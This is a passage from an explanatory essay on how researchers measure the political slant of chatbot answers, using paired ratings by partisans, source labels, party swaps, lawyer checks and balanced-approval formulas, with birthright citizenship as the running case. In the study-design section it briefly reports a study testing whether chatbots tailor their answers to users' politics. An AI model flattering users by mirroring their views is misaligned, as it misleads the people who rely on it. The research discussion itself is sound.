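The key would also have to list what a complete answer includes, or a model could pass by leaving out every fact that is awkward for one side. The key works only where the law is settled. For the question of whether the Court was right, the tester would still need something like paired prompts to see whether the model argues the dissenters' side as well as it argues the majority's.

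## Separating the reader's bias from the answer's slant

Tests that use only the text of an answer can't show how people will perceive it, but people's ratings depend partly on their own politics. Ratings from two opposed groups are therefore more informative than ratings from one. If only Republicans think an answer leans left, their own politics may explain that judgment, but party loyalty can't easily explain it if Democrats agree.

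### Ten thousand readers and 24 models

In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall applied this idea to 24 models from eight companies. They asked the models 30 political questions, then had 10,007 Americans judge the answers. The topics included transgender rights, school vouchers, the death penalty and birthright citizenship (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

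Readers compared pairs of answers without seeing the models' names, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. They picked the more biased answer, or said that both or neither were biased, and then said which way the bias ran, as Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. They made 180,126 judgments, or 18 per person.

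On 18 of the 30 questions, both Democratic and Republican readers perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which had the smallest. The averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

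Perceived slant varied a good deal between models. Fox Business reports an average score of −0.17 for OpenAI's o3 and −0.02 for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, where negative scores mean a slant towards the Democrats. Readers thought o3 leaned left on 27 topics and had no slant on the other three. They thought Gemini leaned left on six, right on three and neither way on 21. If a leftward judgment counts as −1, a rightward one as +1 and a judgment of no slant as 0, then o3's score means that leftward judgments outnumbered rightward ones by 17 in every 100, and most readers could still have seen no slant.

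Two answers about the death penalty show what readers were reacting to. A model from Alibaba said the United States should abolish it because human life is always valuable, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers thought this leaned left. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded that there was no widespread consensus.

Westwood and colleagues then instructed models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides" more often, and readers perceived less slant in them. Polarization Research Lab reports that perceived slant fell mainly among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. But the models were poor at predicting which answers people would find biased, so a developer couldn't simply rely on them to check their own answers.

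In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round that covered the major models available by late summer 2025. Readers again saw a left lean in every model except Gemini, and this time they saw the strongest lean in Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Democrats saw a left lean in three of the five models. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the rankings are out of date, but researchers can reuse the method.

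The number of judgments makes the averages precise only for these 30 questions, and another 30 might have given a different count. Comparing answers in pairs can also make an answer look moderate next to a more slanted one. Since most of the answers leaned the same way, this probably hid some of the lean rather than creating it.

### Are readers just calling facts biased?

Westwood and colleagues reject the explanation that the models were simply right and readers mistook accuracy for bias. They point out that their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts can't resolve, and that members of both parties, as well as independents, saw slant on many of them.

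The second reason is somewhat persuasive. If the answers were accurate and the facts happened to favour the Democrats, Republicans might call the answers biased, but Democrats should call them fair. Instead, many Democrats said the answers leaned towards their own side, which they had no obvious motive to say. A Democrat might have labelled an accurate answer left-leaning because it sounded like something Democrats say. But readers could also answer that neither text was biased, so anyone who used the label for that reason passed over a better option.

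Other research shows that wording alone can change perceived slant. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested this by having a model replace emotionally charged words with milder ones in the titles and subheadings of ten opinion pieces from the left-leaning outlet MSNBC. Raters who compared the versions thought the factual claims had changed in only 24% of their judgments. A separate group of 100 Republicans and conservatives found the milder versions less biased against conservatives, but still rated them 59.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. Tone therefore explains part of the perceived slant, and the rest could come from the arguments, which the rewording was meant to preserve.

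The neutrality instruction doesn't help answer the sceptic. It made models hedge more, and hedging can make a one-sided answer seem less slanted as easily as it can a true one, such as a report of the holding in *Trump v. Barbara*.

The first reason, that the topics are about values, is stronger for some topics than for others. Facts alone can't settle whether the state should execute murderers. But an answer about whether to end birthright citizenship, even as a policy, is likely to mention how courts and officials have long read the Fourteenth Amendment. In 2025 that would have been accurate, but supporters of Trump's order wouldn't have welcomed it. Another topic was whether Russia is an ally. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, criticizing the *Washington Post*'s later test, points out that most conservatives wouldn't call Russia an ally either. Westwood and colleagues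 let their readers decide which answer belongs to which party, but those readers may be relying on stereotypes of the parties.

Hall is fairly open about these limits. He told Harrison that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct, and that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant. The researchers planned a further study of questions where the facts are clear, and Hall thought readers might perceive even a plain "I'll just tell you facts" tone as biased. Until someone runs such a study, the researchers' argument is convincing for the death penalty but much less convincing for "Can the president end birthright citizenship?", which has a correct answer.

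### The midpoint and the gap

Suppose readers rate an answer from −10 (strongly favours Democrats) to +10 (strongly favours Republicans), with 0 for no slant. If D is the Democrats' average rating and R is the Republicans', then

midpoint = (D + R) / 2

gap = D − R.

The ratings below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Midpoint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
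| Answer A | +2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Answer B | −1 | −5 | −3 | 4 |

Each party thinks answer A favours its opponents, as in the hostile media effect. The parties disagree just as much about answer B, but both think it favours the Democrats. A researcher who surveyed only Republicans would learn that they dislike B more than A, but not that Democrats also see B's lean. On most questions, the results of Westwood and colleagues resemble those for answer B, because both parties saw a left lean and Republicans saw a stronger one.

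The midpoint and the gap can also move separately in real data. Jia and Liu had Trump's opponents and supporters rate headlines about him from −5 to +5. Under a reporter's byline, the midpoint between the two groups' ratings was about −2.4 for hostile headlines and 0.1 for neutral ones, so it changed with the text. When Jia and Liu credited the neutral headlines to an algorithm instead, the midpoint stayed at about 0.1 but the gap grew from 0.5 to 0.9. The text was the same, so the wider gap, if it was more than chance, came from the readers' reactions.

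Averaging everyone's ratings is a poor substitute for the midpoint, because the average depends on how many raters each party has. If 60% of answer A's raters were Democrats, its average would be +0.4, and it would seem to favour Republicans. This is a practical problem with online panels. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how people on opposite sides of an issue rate models' answers. They quickly found enough liberals and moderates but had to raise the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to recruit more conservatives.

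### Why the midpoint is still not actual slant

It is tempting to conclude that answer B has an actual slant of −3 and that the remaining disagreement is the readers' own bias. Writing out what goes into each rating shows why this doesn't follow. Let a be the answer's actual slant by some stated standard, e an error or habit of judgment that both parties share, and d and r the extra pull of Democrats' and Republicans' own loyalties. Then

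D = a + e + d

R = a + e + r

midpoint = a + e + (d + r) / 2

gap = d − r.

The midpoint of the two average ratings equals the actual slant only if there is no shared error and the two loyalties cancel out, or if the shared error happens to offset whatever remains of the loyalties. Two averages can't determine four unknowns: the slant, the shared error and the two loyalties. Asking more people doesn't help, because it only measures the same two averages more precisely.

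Loyalty may shift one party's ratings more than the other's. If it moves Democrats' ratings of an unslanted answer by +1 and Republicans' by −5, the midpoint is −2 and the answer appears to lean left. This could realistically happen in the United States, where Republicans have heard more warnings than Democrats about biased media and "woke" AI.

Readers in both parties may also share a mistake. If an answer wrongly reports a 6–3 constitutional ruling in *Barbara*, they may rate it exactly as they would a correct report, and the ratings will not show an actual slant.

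Finally, an accurate answer may favour a side. "The Supreme Court ruled against the president's order" is bad news for the order's supporters, and readers in both parties might reasonably rate it −3 if they think they are being asked whom the answer helps. If the answer is judged by accuracy, a is 0 and e is −3, because readers in both parties are rating the effect of the law rather than a fault in the answer.

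The Beirut experiment suggests that readers with no strong loyalty can't settle how slanted an answer is. On a scale where 5 meant fair, the midpoint between the pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students' averages was 4.8, but the neutral students' average was 3.8. The ratings can't show which figure is closer to the footage's actual slant.

### Hiding the source and then faking it

The first step is to keep the model's reputation from influencing readers, so Westwood et al. and Stray et al. both hid which model had written each answer. The xAI results suggest that this made a difference. Readers placed xAI's models among the most left-leaning, although Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI. Some readers would probably have judged the answers by the model's name if they had seen it.

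Even when the source is hidden, readers who know they are rating a machine bring their opinions of machines. Blind ratings also can't predict how people will judge the same answer inside ChatGPT, where the name is on the screen.

To measure how much a chatbot's name affects readers' ratings, researchers can randomly credit the same answer to different chatbots. Some readers see it credited to one with a liberal reputation, and others to one with a conservative reputation. Both groups read the same text, so any difference between their average ratings, beyond chance, comes from the label rather than the answer's slant. Some of the labels have to be false, so the researchers should tell participants afterwards.

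*Label Over Logic?* (2026) used this method to study how people judge comments credited to a human, an AI, a mixture of the two, or nobody. Trust was 0.46 points lower and overall evaluations were 0.48 points lower when the label named only an AI than when it named a human with AI help. Many participants knew AI systems well and used them often, but the labels still affected them.

About 82% of the participants correctly identified the label they had seen. Dropping the rest after random assignment can make the groups unequal again, because people who notice a label may differ from those who don't, and some labels are easier to notice than others. Keeping everyone in the analysis is safer, though it gives a smaller estimate of the label's effect.

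DiGiuseppe and Robison came closest to testing a political label for a model when they warned participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Republicans started out more likely to perceive such a bias, but the warnings made members of both parties more likely to perceive it, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. Republicans' greater tendency to see bias may therefore partly reflect what they have been told. But participants rated ChatGPT as a whole, after live conversations that differed from person to person. A cleaner test for legal answers would attach the warnings to one fixed text.

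### Changing who wins

Neither control deals with accurate answers that favour a side. For those, researchers can keep the legal facts the same and swap the parties. Kahan and colleagues did this when they changed only who had left the water containers in the desert and why.

Imagine an invented statute that plainly forbids presidents to withhold road money from states, and a president who withholds it. The answer says that this was unlawful and explains why. Half the readers see a version in which the president is a Republican, and the other half see the same words about a Democrat. These ratings are again made up:

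| President in the case | Democrats | Republicans | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| Democrat | +5 | +1 | +3 |

On its own, the first row, which repeats answer B above, looks like evidence of a left lean. The lean reverses in the second row, where the other party's president loses, and the two midpoints average 0, so the readers were responding to who lost. If the midpoint in the second row had been only +1, the average would have been −1, a small lean towards the Democrats that the outcome can't explain. That lean might come from the wording, or from readers in both parties believing that chatbots lean left.

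The same swap can test the model instead of the readers. A tester would ask the model about both versions of the case and compare its answers. If it calls the Republican's action unlawful and the Democrat's "legally complex", the answers are slanted by the standard of equal treatment, whatever any reader thinks. This differs from paired prompts, in which the user asks for opposite sides of one dispute. The model test and the reader test should be run separately. If readers rated a fresh answer to each version, nobody could tell whether a change in ratings came from the different text or from the readers' bias.

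*Barbara* is hard to swap because most readers know which president signed the order. Invented cases avoid that problem but may provoke weaker feelings. The littering case did provoke people, perhaps because it was about the border, so researchers should make their invented disputes resemble real ones.

### Answers that lean on purpose

A rating of −3 is hard to interpret without knowing how the same readers would rate a truly one-sided answer. Researchers can find out by mixing in answers written to favour each side.

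Stray and colleagues did this, although they used the answers to measure approval. They had GPT-5.4 write answers that each took one side on 20 issues, and people on each side of the issue scored their approval from 0 to 1. The conservative side gave an average of 0.74 to answers that took its side and 0.47 to answers that took the other. The liberal side gave 0.75 and 0.48, so approval fell by 0.27 in both groups. If conservatives reacted more strongly to hostile text in general, their approval should have fallen further. This is modest evidence that the two groups' loyalties roughly cancel, at least for approval of answers whose source is hidden.

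The single-side answers also provide a ruler. Subtract the liberal side's approval from the conservative side's, and call the result x for the answer of interest. Let c be the midpoint between the results for the two single-side answers, and h half the distance between them. The answer's position is then

(x − c) / h,

which is −1 for an answer as liberal as the liberal reference and +1 for one as conservative as the conservative reference. The references scored −0.28 and +0.26, so c = −0.01 and h = 0.27. GPT's default answers scored −0.12, which puts them at about −0.4, or two-fifths of the way from the centre to an answer written for the liberal side. That is easier to interpret than a raw difference of 0.12, though it still measures approval and not actual slant.

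References can also reveal that a judge, human or model, has misplaced the political centre. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles whose leaning was already labelled. The models often classified neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Without the existing labels, the researchers would have seen many "left-leaning" verdicts and might have concluded that the news itself leaned left.

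Some readers don't notice a political lean even when it is deliberate. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) gave fact-checking chatbots left-wing or right-wing politics, and most participants perceived the lean correctly. But when participants rated how far the chatbot's politics were from their own, the ratings for like-minded and opposing chatbots overlapped a lot. In a random pair of ratings, one of each kind, the opposing chatbot would be rated further away only about 65% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance. If readers are this uncertain about a deliberate lean, a small average rating for a default answer doesn't prove that its lean is small.

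The scale's accuracy depends on the single-side answers at its ends. One model wrote all of these answers for Stray and colleagues, and if it argued better for liberals than for conservatives, the scale's centre would be in the wrong place. Someone who knows the subject has to confirm that the answers for each side are equally one-sided.

### Lawyers who haven't seen the ratings

None of these controls can expose a legal error that readers from both parties overlook, so lawyers also have to check the answers. The lawyers should include both supporters and opponents of the order, and they should not know which model wrote an answer or how readers rated it. A lawyer who has heard that Republicans hated an answer may look harder for mistakes that hurt Republicans.

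Each lawyer would mark every legal statement as right, wrong or open to dispute, note which side any mistake helps, and list what the answer should have mentioned. Where lawyers from both sides agree, their judgments measure the answer's slant without relying on readers. Where they split by outlook, the point is probably open to dispute, and the study should report the split instead of an average.

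Two answers from Stray and colleagues' study show why this separation is needed. In one, GPT argues for ending birthright citizenship and tells the reader that a child "can receive citizenship through the parents" or through naturalisation. The researchers had instructed the model to state its arguments directly as facts, so a reader can't easily tell whether this describes the law or proposes what it should be. In the other, Claude's default answer, a participant complained that the opposing view was called "deeply difficult to defend". The phrase could be needless editorialising or a fair summary of the precedents at the time, and readers' ratings can't show which.

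The lawyers' findings and the readers' ratings use different units, so we can't subtract one from the other. Two mistakes in favour of the Democrats, for example, don't equal −2 on the readers' scale. We have to compare patterns instead, such as whether answers with more mistakes favouring one side also have midpoints further in that direction.

### One study of contested legal questions

The researchers would first choose perhaps 40 legal questions, some settled and some open. Half would come from real disputes such as *Barbara*, and half would be invented so that the researchers could vary the president's party. They would save one default answer to each question and show every reader the same text, because a model may adapt to the person asking. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested for this by having other models pose as users with different politics in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. If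 readers each asked the question themselves, a small gap between the parties might mean only that the model had given each reader an answer they liked.

For each question, readers would be equally likely to see the default answer, a single-side answer for either side, an accurate answer the lawyers had approved, or a copy of that answer with one planted error. For *Barbara*, the error could again be a 6–3 constitutional ruling. If readers in both parties rated the accurate answer and the altered copy the same, the researchers would know that ratings can't detect that kind of slant.

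The lawyers would finish before the first reader started. Readers would then see each answer under a randomly chosen label: no source, a chatbot with a liberal reputation, or one with a conservative reputation. Each reader would see only one version of each invented case, since anyone who saw both would guess the study's purpose. Stray and colleagues also removed bold type and headings and varied which side came first in balanced answers, and both precautions are easy to copy.

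The study should record both readers' party and their position on each issue. Stray and colleagues criticise Westwood and colleagues for relying on party. When Stray and colleagues asked their own participants about four issues, most gave a mixture of liberal and conservative positions. A Republican who opposed Trump's order may read an answer about *Barbara* much as a Democrat does. Grouping that person with the order's supporters would make the gap between supporters and opponents look smaller than it is.

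The number of readers needed is manageable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a label effect of 0.2 standard deviations within one party, at the 5% significance level, the study needs about 390 readers per label. With two parties and three labels, that comes to about 2,400 people if each rates one answer. Detecting a 0.2 standard deviation difference between the parties' label effects takes twice as many. Westwood and colleagues had more than 10,000. The study also needs multiple questions, because even thousands of ratings of a single answer apply only to that answer.

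Some results would be easy to interpret. If the lawyers found no errors or omissions, and the midpoint leaned left when a Republican president lost and equally far right when a Democratic president lost, the perceived slant would come from the outcome, and a developer would have no reason to change the answer. If the lawyers agreed that the answers left out the dissenters' best argument, the developer would need to fix that omission even if both parties called the answers fair. If the gap was small when the answers had no label and large when they carried the company's name, readers would be reacting to the name, and rewriting the answers would do little.

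Researchers have already done several parts of this separately.

| Part of the design | Closest existing work | Still to do for legal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties rate the same text, source hidden | Westwood and colleagues; Stray and colleagues | Use questions with settled answers |
| Random source labels | *Label Over Logic?*; DiGiuseppe and Robison | Put political labels on one fixed answer |
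| Parties swapped in identical facts | Kahan and colleagues | Have readers rate an answer instead of deciding the case |
| Answers of known slant | Stray and colleagues | Confirm that the two sides' answers are equally one-sided |
| Accuracy check by opposed lawyers, blind to the ratings | None of these studies | All of it |

The missing check could start with the 1,600 answers and ratings that Stray and colleagues have released, which include eight answers to each of ten questions about birthright citizenship. Lawyers could grade those 80 answers without seeing the ratings, using the law as it stood before the Court's ruling, since the study came out in May 2026. Each answer has only about 19 readers, or roughly nine per side, which is too few to calculate a reliable midpoint for any single answer. But the 80 answers together have nearly 1,500 readings, which should be enough for a first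 look at whether the answers that lawyers find inaccurate are the ones that readers call biased.

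## Which ways of answering earn trust in both parties

Stray and colleagues collected those 1,600 answers to find out which kinds of answers people on both sides of an issue would approve of. Their survey applies the standard of maximum equal approval to disputes about policy and values, so it can't show whether an answer that pleases both sides also gets the law right. The closest evidence on that question comes from research on journalists who tell their readers which side of a dispute is correct.

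### The formula

Suppose people on both sides of a dispute rate several answers to the same question. Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be each side's average approval of answer y to question x. Stray and colleagues choose the neutral answer in two steps.

They begin by discarding every answer that another answer beats, meaning that the other scores at least as high with both sides and higher with at least one. The answers left over form the Pareto frontier, P(x), a term from economics for the options where one side can gain only if the other loses. They then take the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

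y\* = the y in P(x) that minimises |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|.

The survey's average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, can illustrate the rule if we treat them as ratings of answers to a single question. Stray and colleagues applied the rule to each issue separately, but it works the same way with the averages.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | Yes |
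| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | No |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | No |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | No |
| GPT, written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | Yes |

Claude's default answer beats Gemini's and Llama's, and the balanced answer beats Grok's. Of the five remaining answers, the balanced one has the smallest gap, at 0.01, so it is the choice under the rule.

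Grok's default has an equally small gap, which is why the rule needs its first step. Without that step, an answer that both sides dislike equally would be judged just as neutral as one that both sides like.

The choice of |s₁ − s₂| matters little in practice. Stray and colleagues also tried the ratio of the two scores and maximising the lower score, and the balanced answer ranked first equally often with each method.

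### What 7,434 people approved of

Stray and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and grouped them by their position on each issue rather than by party. The 20 issues included abortion, gun control, deportation and birthright citizenship. Each issue had ten questions, nearly all taken from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it. Five models answered every question in about 150 words. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced one.

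GPT made the balanced answer by shortening the two single-side answers to paragraphs of equal length. It added an opening that acknowledged several perspectives and a closing that described the trade-offs without taking a side.

Each participant saw one answer on each of four issues and rated it on statements such as "I approve of this AI response". The scores measure how strongly participants agreed, not the percentage who approved. "Neither agree nor disagree" counts as 0.5 and "agree" as 0.75, so the balanced answer's scores of 0.68 and 0.69 are a little short of "agree", though few answers did better with both sides.

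The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other answer did so on more than 15%. The most useful comparison is between GPT-5.4's balanced answer and its default answer, because the same model wrote both. Approval of the balanced answer was 0.08 higher on the conservative side and 0.03 lower on the liberal side. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.4, and a model whose default leaned less would have less to gain from balancing its answers.

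People preferred answers that took their own side, but only slightly. On average, approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% lower on each side than approval of the answer favouring that side. When the statement was "This AI response is fair", the difference was no more than about 2%. The second figure is closer to what Stray originally proposed to measure, whether people would say an answer fairly includes their perspective. It seems that many people can prefer an answer that agrees with them and still recognise another as fair.

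The averages don't show some large losses in approval. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one written for their side. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute this to people who object to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". This fits one explanation of the hostile media effect, that partisans apply different standards of fairness. But giving both sides equal length doesn't guarantee arguments of equal quality, and some conservatives may have thought that GPT chose weak arguments against abortion.

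Participants gave very low ratings to only 4% of the balanced answers they read, compared with 7% of the defaults and 14% of the single-side answers. In 45% of the cases where a balanced answer got a very low rating, the participant complained that it was one-sided, even though it gave both sides the same number of lines. This looks like the hostile media effect in a small minority of readers.

People who disliked a balanced answer were also more likely than those who disliked a default answer to complain that it was unclear (20% against 10%) or gave false balance (10% against 6%). People who liked a balanced answer were less likely than those who liked a default answer to praise it for being clear and concise (72% against 82%). A model sorted the comments into these categories, so the figures are approximate.

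Charged questions lowered approval, especially of the default answers. One question on birthright citizenship says that a child raised in a country "knows no other home" and asks how anyone could justify denying that child citizenship. Participants saw the question above the answer, so some may have been reacting to the question's tone rather than to the answer. Either way, testing a model only with polite questions will make it look better than it would with angry users.

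Participants agreed less with "I can trust this AI" than with "I approve of this AI response", but the two ratings were correlated, and the balanced answer scored highest on both. Participants rated one answer at a time, without knowing its source. They didn't have to choose between a balanced chatbot and one that always agreed with them, so the survey can't show which they would keep using.

### Birthright citizenship and hate speech

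Two of the 20 issues are close to contested legal questions. On one, participants said whether they supported or opposed "ending" birthright citizenship. They could give that opinion about what the law should be without knowing what the law is. At least one answer on this issue scored above 0.60 with both sides, as on every other issue.

One participant objected to Claude's phrase "deeply difficult to defend". Even if that was a fair summary of the precedents, Claude gave a judgment without a reason. In the spring of 2026, it could have written that several federal courts had blocked the order, which the order's supporters could have checked, though they might not have liked it.

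Stray and colleagues based their hate speech question on Knight Foundation surveys, which first told people that the Supreme Court has "repeatedly ruled" that hate speech is legally protected. The new version leaves out this statement of the law and asks only whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. The best answers scored 0.70 with both sides, among the highest results in the survey.

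Most of the models' default answers on hate speech got more approval from people who want it protected, whom the study counts as the conservative side. The models may have argued that side better, or they may have correctly reported the Court's rulings, which would please people who like those rulings. In the second case, the survey counted accuracy about the law as a conservative lean. Someone would have to read the answers to find out which happened.

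Stray and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They deliberately chose value disputes and argue that most real controversies involve values, including values about which sources to believe. They repeat Stray's argument that readers will mark down misleading answers, but leave testing it to future research. Participants seldom complained about factual errors, even in answers they strongly disliked (6% of cases for default answers and 4% for balanced ones), so either the answers contained few errors or the readers missed them.

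The method has another weakness for law because it can leave out a view that matters legally but has little public support. To avoid picking the sides by hand, Stray and colleagues suggest finding them in opinion surveys. If an answer has room for k positions, every like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the people surveyed should get one. With room for three positions, a group would need a third of those surveyed to be sure of a place. Stray and colleagues describe this as representing people rather than ideas. But probably few people hold Justice Kavanaugh's view in *Trump v. Barbara*, that the order broke a statute which Congress could rewrite. His view would have no guaranteed place in the answer, even though, if one justice in the majority changed sides, it would decide whether such a rewrite could survive.

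### Refusing

A refusal treats both sides alike and is hard to call slanted, but Stray and colleagues point out that an answer can have no slant and still fail their standard. They didn't include a refusal among their eight answers, so its score is unknown. If both sides prefer a balanced answer to a refusal, as seems likely, the first step of the formula eliminates the refusal.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people want an answer. Of the participants who liked a default answer, 16% praised it for engaging with a controversial topic, as did 24% of those who liked a single-side answer. However, these participants chose to take a survey about political answers, and people who would rather chatbots stayed out of politics may be harder to recruit.

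### Rewording and attribution

Milder wording would be a convenient way to earn trust if it worked, because developers can change a model's vocabulary more easily than its arguments. In the first of two experiments in *Can AI Debias the News?*, 176 Republicans read ten MSNBC headlines. Each headline was randomly shown either in its original form or with milder words chosen by OpenAI's o3-mini, which changed an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act to a "criticism" of it.

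The milder words made no detectable difference. Trust rose by 0.05 on a seven-point scale, well within chance, and Republicans saw about as much bias as before. Yet the people who compared the two versions side by side had rated the milder ones as less biased. A chatbot's user sees only one version, so developers who choose between drafts by comparing them may overestimate how much users will care about milder wording.

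The second experiment gave o3-mini more freedom by letting it restructure sentences and attribute claims. For example, it changed a headline that called a policy "a license to discriminate" to say that the policy was "viewed as permitting discrimination". This time, trust rose by 0.37 points among 176 Republicans and by 0.16 among 172 Democrats. Republicans also saw less bias, and there was no sign that Democrats resented the change. Trust rose more among people who distrusted the media.

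Part of the gain may have come from weakening the claim. In 38% of their judgments, people who compared the versions thought a factual claim had changed, up from 24% for the simple word swaps. "Viewed as" turns an accusation into an unattributed opinion. That may improve an opinion headline, but "The order is viewed as unconstitutional" would be a serious mistake in a legal answer, because it presents a Supreme Court holding as just someone's opinion.

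"Five justices held that the order violates the Constitution" also attributes the claim, but it identifies who made it without weakening the holding. The experiment can't show whether this kind of attribution earns trust, because the reframed headlines changed several things at once and none cited a court.

The researchers also had models simulate the participants, giving each simulated reader a real participant's age, gender, race and attitudes. In the first experiment, o3-mini predicted that its own word swaps would raise trust by 0.27 points, about five times the rise among real people. Five other OpenAI models, including GPT-5, also predicted effects that didn't occur. In the second experiment, o3-mini predicted that Republicans would see 0.96 points less bias, but the real drop was 0.34. Three of the models also predicted a backlash among Democrats, which did not occur.

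These models are old, and newer ones may predict people's responses better. Stray and colleagues suggest using simulated readers to rate new answers automatically, once researchers have checked the simulated ratings against the survey's real ones. The headline experiments show why that check is necessary, since a developer who relied on o3-mini would have wrongly concluded that the word swaps worked and shipped them.

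Telling a model to be neutral, as Westwood and colleagues did, changes more than individual words. Users were more likely to trust the more neutrally worded answers, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Those answers hedge, which suits a dispute about the death penalty better than a question the Supreme Court has answered.

### Citing sources

The case for citing sources is stronger in law than in most subjects, because the source is often the law itself. A reader who doubts a model's account of *Barbara* can read the opinion. The explanations in Community Notes raised trust among supporters of both parties, which suggests that showing the grounds for a claim helps. But those explanations combined reasons with sources, so the effect of sources alone is unclear.

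In Stray and colleagues' survey, people who strongly disliked an answer complained about a lack of evidence or citations in 10% to 12% of cases. People who liked an answer praised its evidence in 10% of cases for default answers and 3% for balanced ones. A model that has only 150 words to cover two sides has little room for evidence. These figures don't isolate the effect of a citation. To do that, researchers would have to show people the same legal answer with and without its links, and record how many people open them.

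A citation can also lead readers to trust an answer more than they should. Few people will read a 194-page decision to check one sentence, so a link to *Barbara* would make the false claim of a 6–3 constitutional ruling look as well supported as the true claim. Quoting the line that supports the claim is safer because readers can immediately compare the quote with the claim.

### Saying which side is right

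Reporters often quote two politicians who contradict each other without resolving the dispute, even when the reporter could look up the answer. Raymond Pingree, a communication researcher, gave the example of opponents of President Obama's health care bill who said it would create "death panels", a claim anyone could have checked by reading the bill. Newswatch's *Passive news reports may lead readers to feel they can't find the truth* (2011) describes an experiment in which Pingree gave 538 college students one of four nearly identical stories, with two factual disputes, about an invented health care bill. As the headline suggests, leaving such disputes unresolved may make readers doubt that they can find out what is true in politics.

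Pingree, Brossard and McLeod (2014), in *Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs, news evaluations, information seeking*, later tested what happens when the reporter does resolve the dispute, which researchers call adjudication. They found that it could correct readers' beliefs. Readers also thought better of the news and were more likely to say they would use it again. This is encouraging for a model that states the law plainly, because readers might have punished the reporter for taking sides.

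Adjudication made readers who cared little about the issues less confident that they could work out the truth about politics. It also made politics seem more complicated to them, according to the American Press Institute. This may be less of a problem for models, since people who ask a chatbot a question presumably have some interest in the answer.

The bigger gap is that the experiment didn't cover disputes in which the facts clearly favour one side, which the American Press Institute lists as a subject for later research. *Barbara* is such a dispute, at least on whether the order is in force. Readers may welcome a referee who sometimes rules for each side, but feel differently about one who tells them that their side lost.

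A model can also describe both positions and report how the experts or the evidence divide between them, which journalism researchers call weight-of-evidence reporting. In law, the model could write that five justices read the Citizenship Clause one way and four declined to join them. This keeps the dissenters in the answer without making the sides look equal. This approach lies between adjudication and balance, so the experiments on adjudication support it only indirectly.

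### When balance misleads

Presenting both sides equally can win trust even when the facts don't justify equal treatment. Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers*, describes Infobot, a chatbot that offered people eight headlines about climate change. Four represented mainstream science, and four argued against climate action or called climate change a hoax.

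In the first of two studies, 177 Americans read at least four of Infobot's summaries. Those with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted it more than the others and were keener to use such a chatbot again. The same happened in the second study, of 58 people chosen specifically for their beliefs about climate change. The researchers think conspiracy believers saw Infobot as fair because it gave their views equal standing with mainstream science.

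That explanation is plausible, but neither study included a one-sided chatbot for comparison, so conspiracy believers might have trusted any machine more than they trust journalists. In the first study, they also spent less time reading the mainstream summaries than the alternative ones, so trusting the chatbot didn't mean they took in both sides equally.

Shreya Dubey, who led the research, warned that careless use of the feature that made the chatbot appealing could "end up legitimising misinformation". A balanced answer about whether Trump's order is in force would carry the same risk. It might well please the order's supporters, and a high approval score would then reward the model for leaving them misinformed.

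### Forecasting a ruling

Before June 30, 2026, a model could have avoided taking a side on the meaning of "jurisdiction" by forecasting what the Court would do. It might have given an 80% chance that the Court would strike down the order. Someone could then check the model's forecasts over many cases, which they couldn't do with a statement like "Both sides have strong arguments". If the forecasts are good, about 80% of the events that the model gives an 80% chance should happen.

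A forecast must specify the exact outcome being predicted. "The order will be struck down" and "The Court will hold that the order violates the Constitution" needed different probabilities because they were different predictions, as Justice Kavanaugh's vote showed.

The National Constitution Center's *In birthright citizenship opinions a major constitutional disagreement* says a law adding exceptions to birthright citizenship would face "steep odds" in the current Court. One reader may take that to mean a one-in-three chance and another one in fifty. A number would remove the ambiguity but look more precise than the model's knowledge of the nine justices justifies.

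None of the experiments above tested whether forecasts earn trust. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a general warning about AI bias did not make ChatGPT less persuasive, which is weak evidence that admitting uncertainty does little harm. A supporter of the order could still read "80%" as the model's opinion of the order's merits. The model should say that it is predicting the justices' votes and give its reasons, such as their questions at oral argument.

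### Two answers to one question

Suppose someone asks, "Can the president end birthright citizenship?" The answer below is balanced throughout and follows the plan that Stray and colleagues gave GPT.

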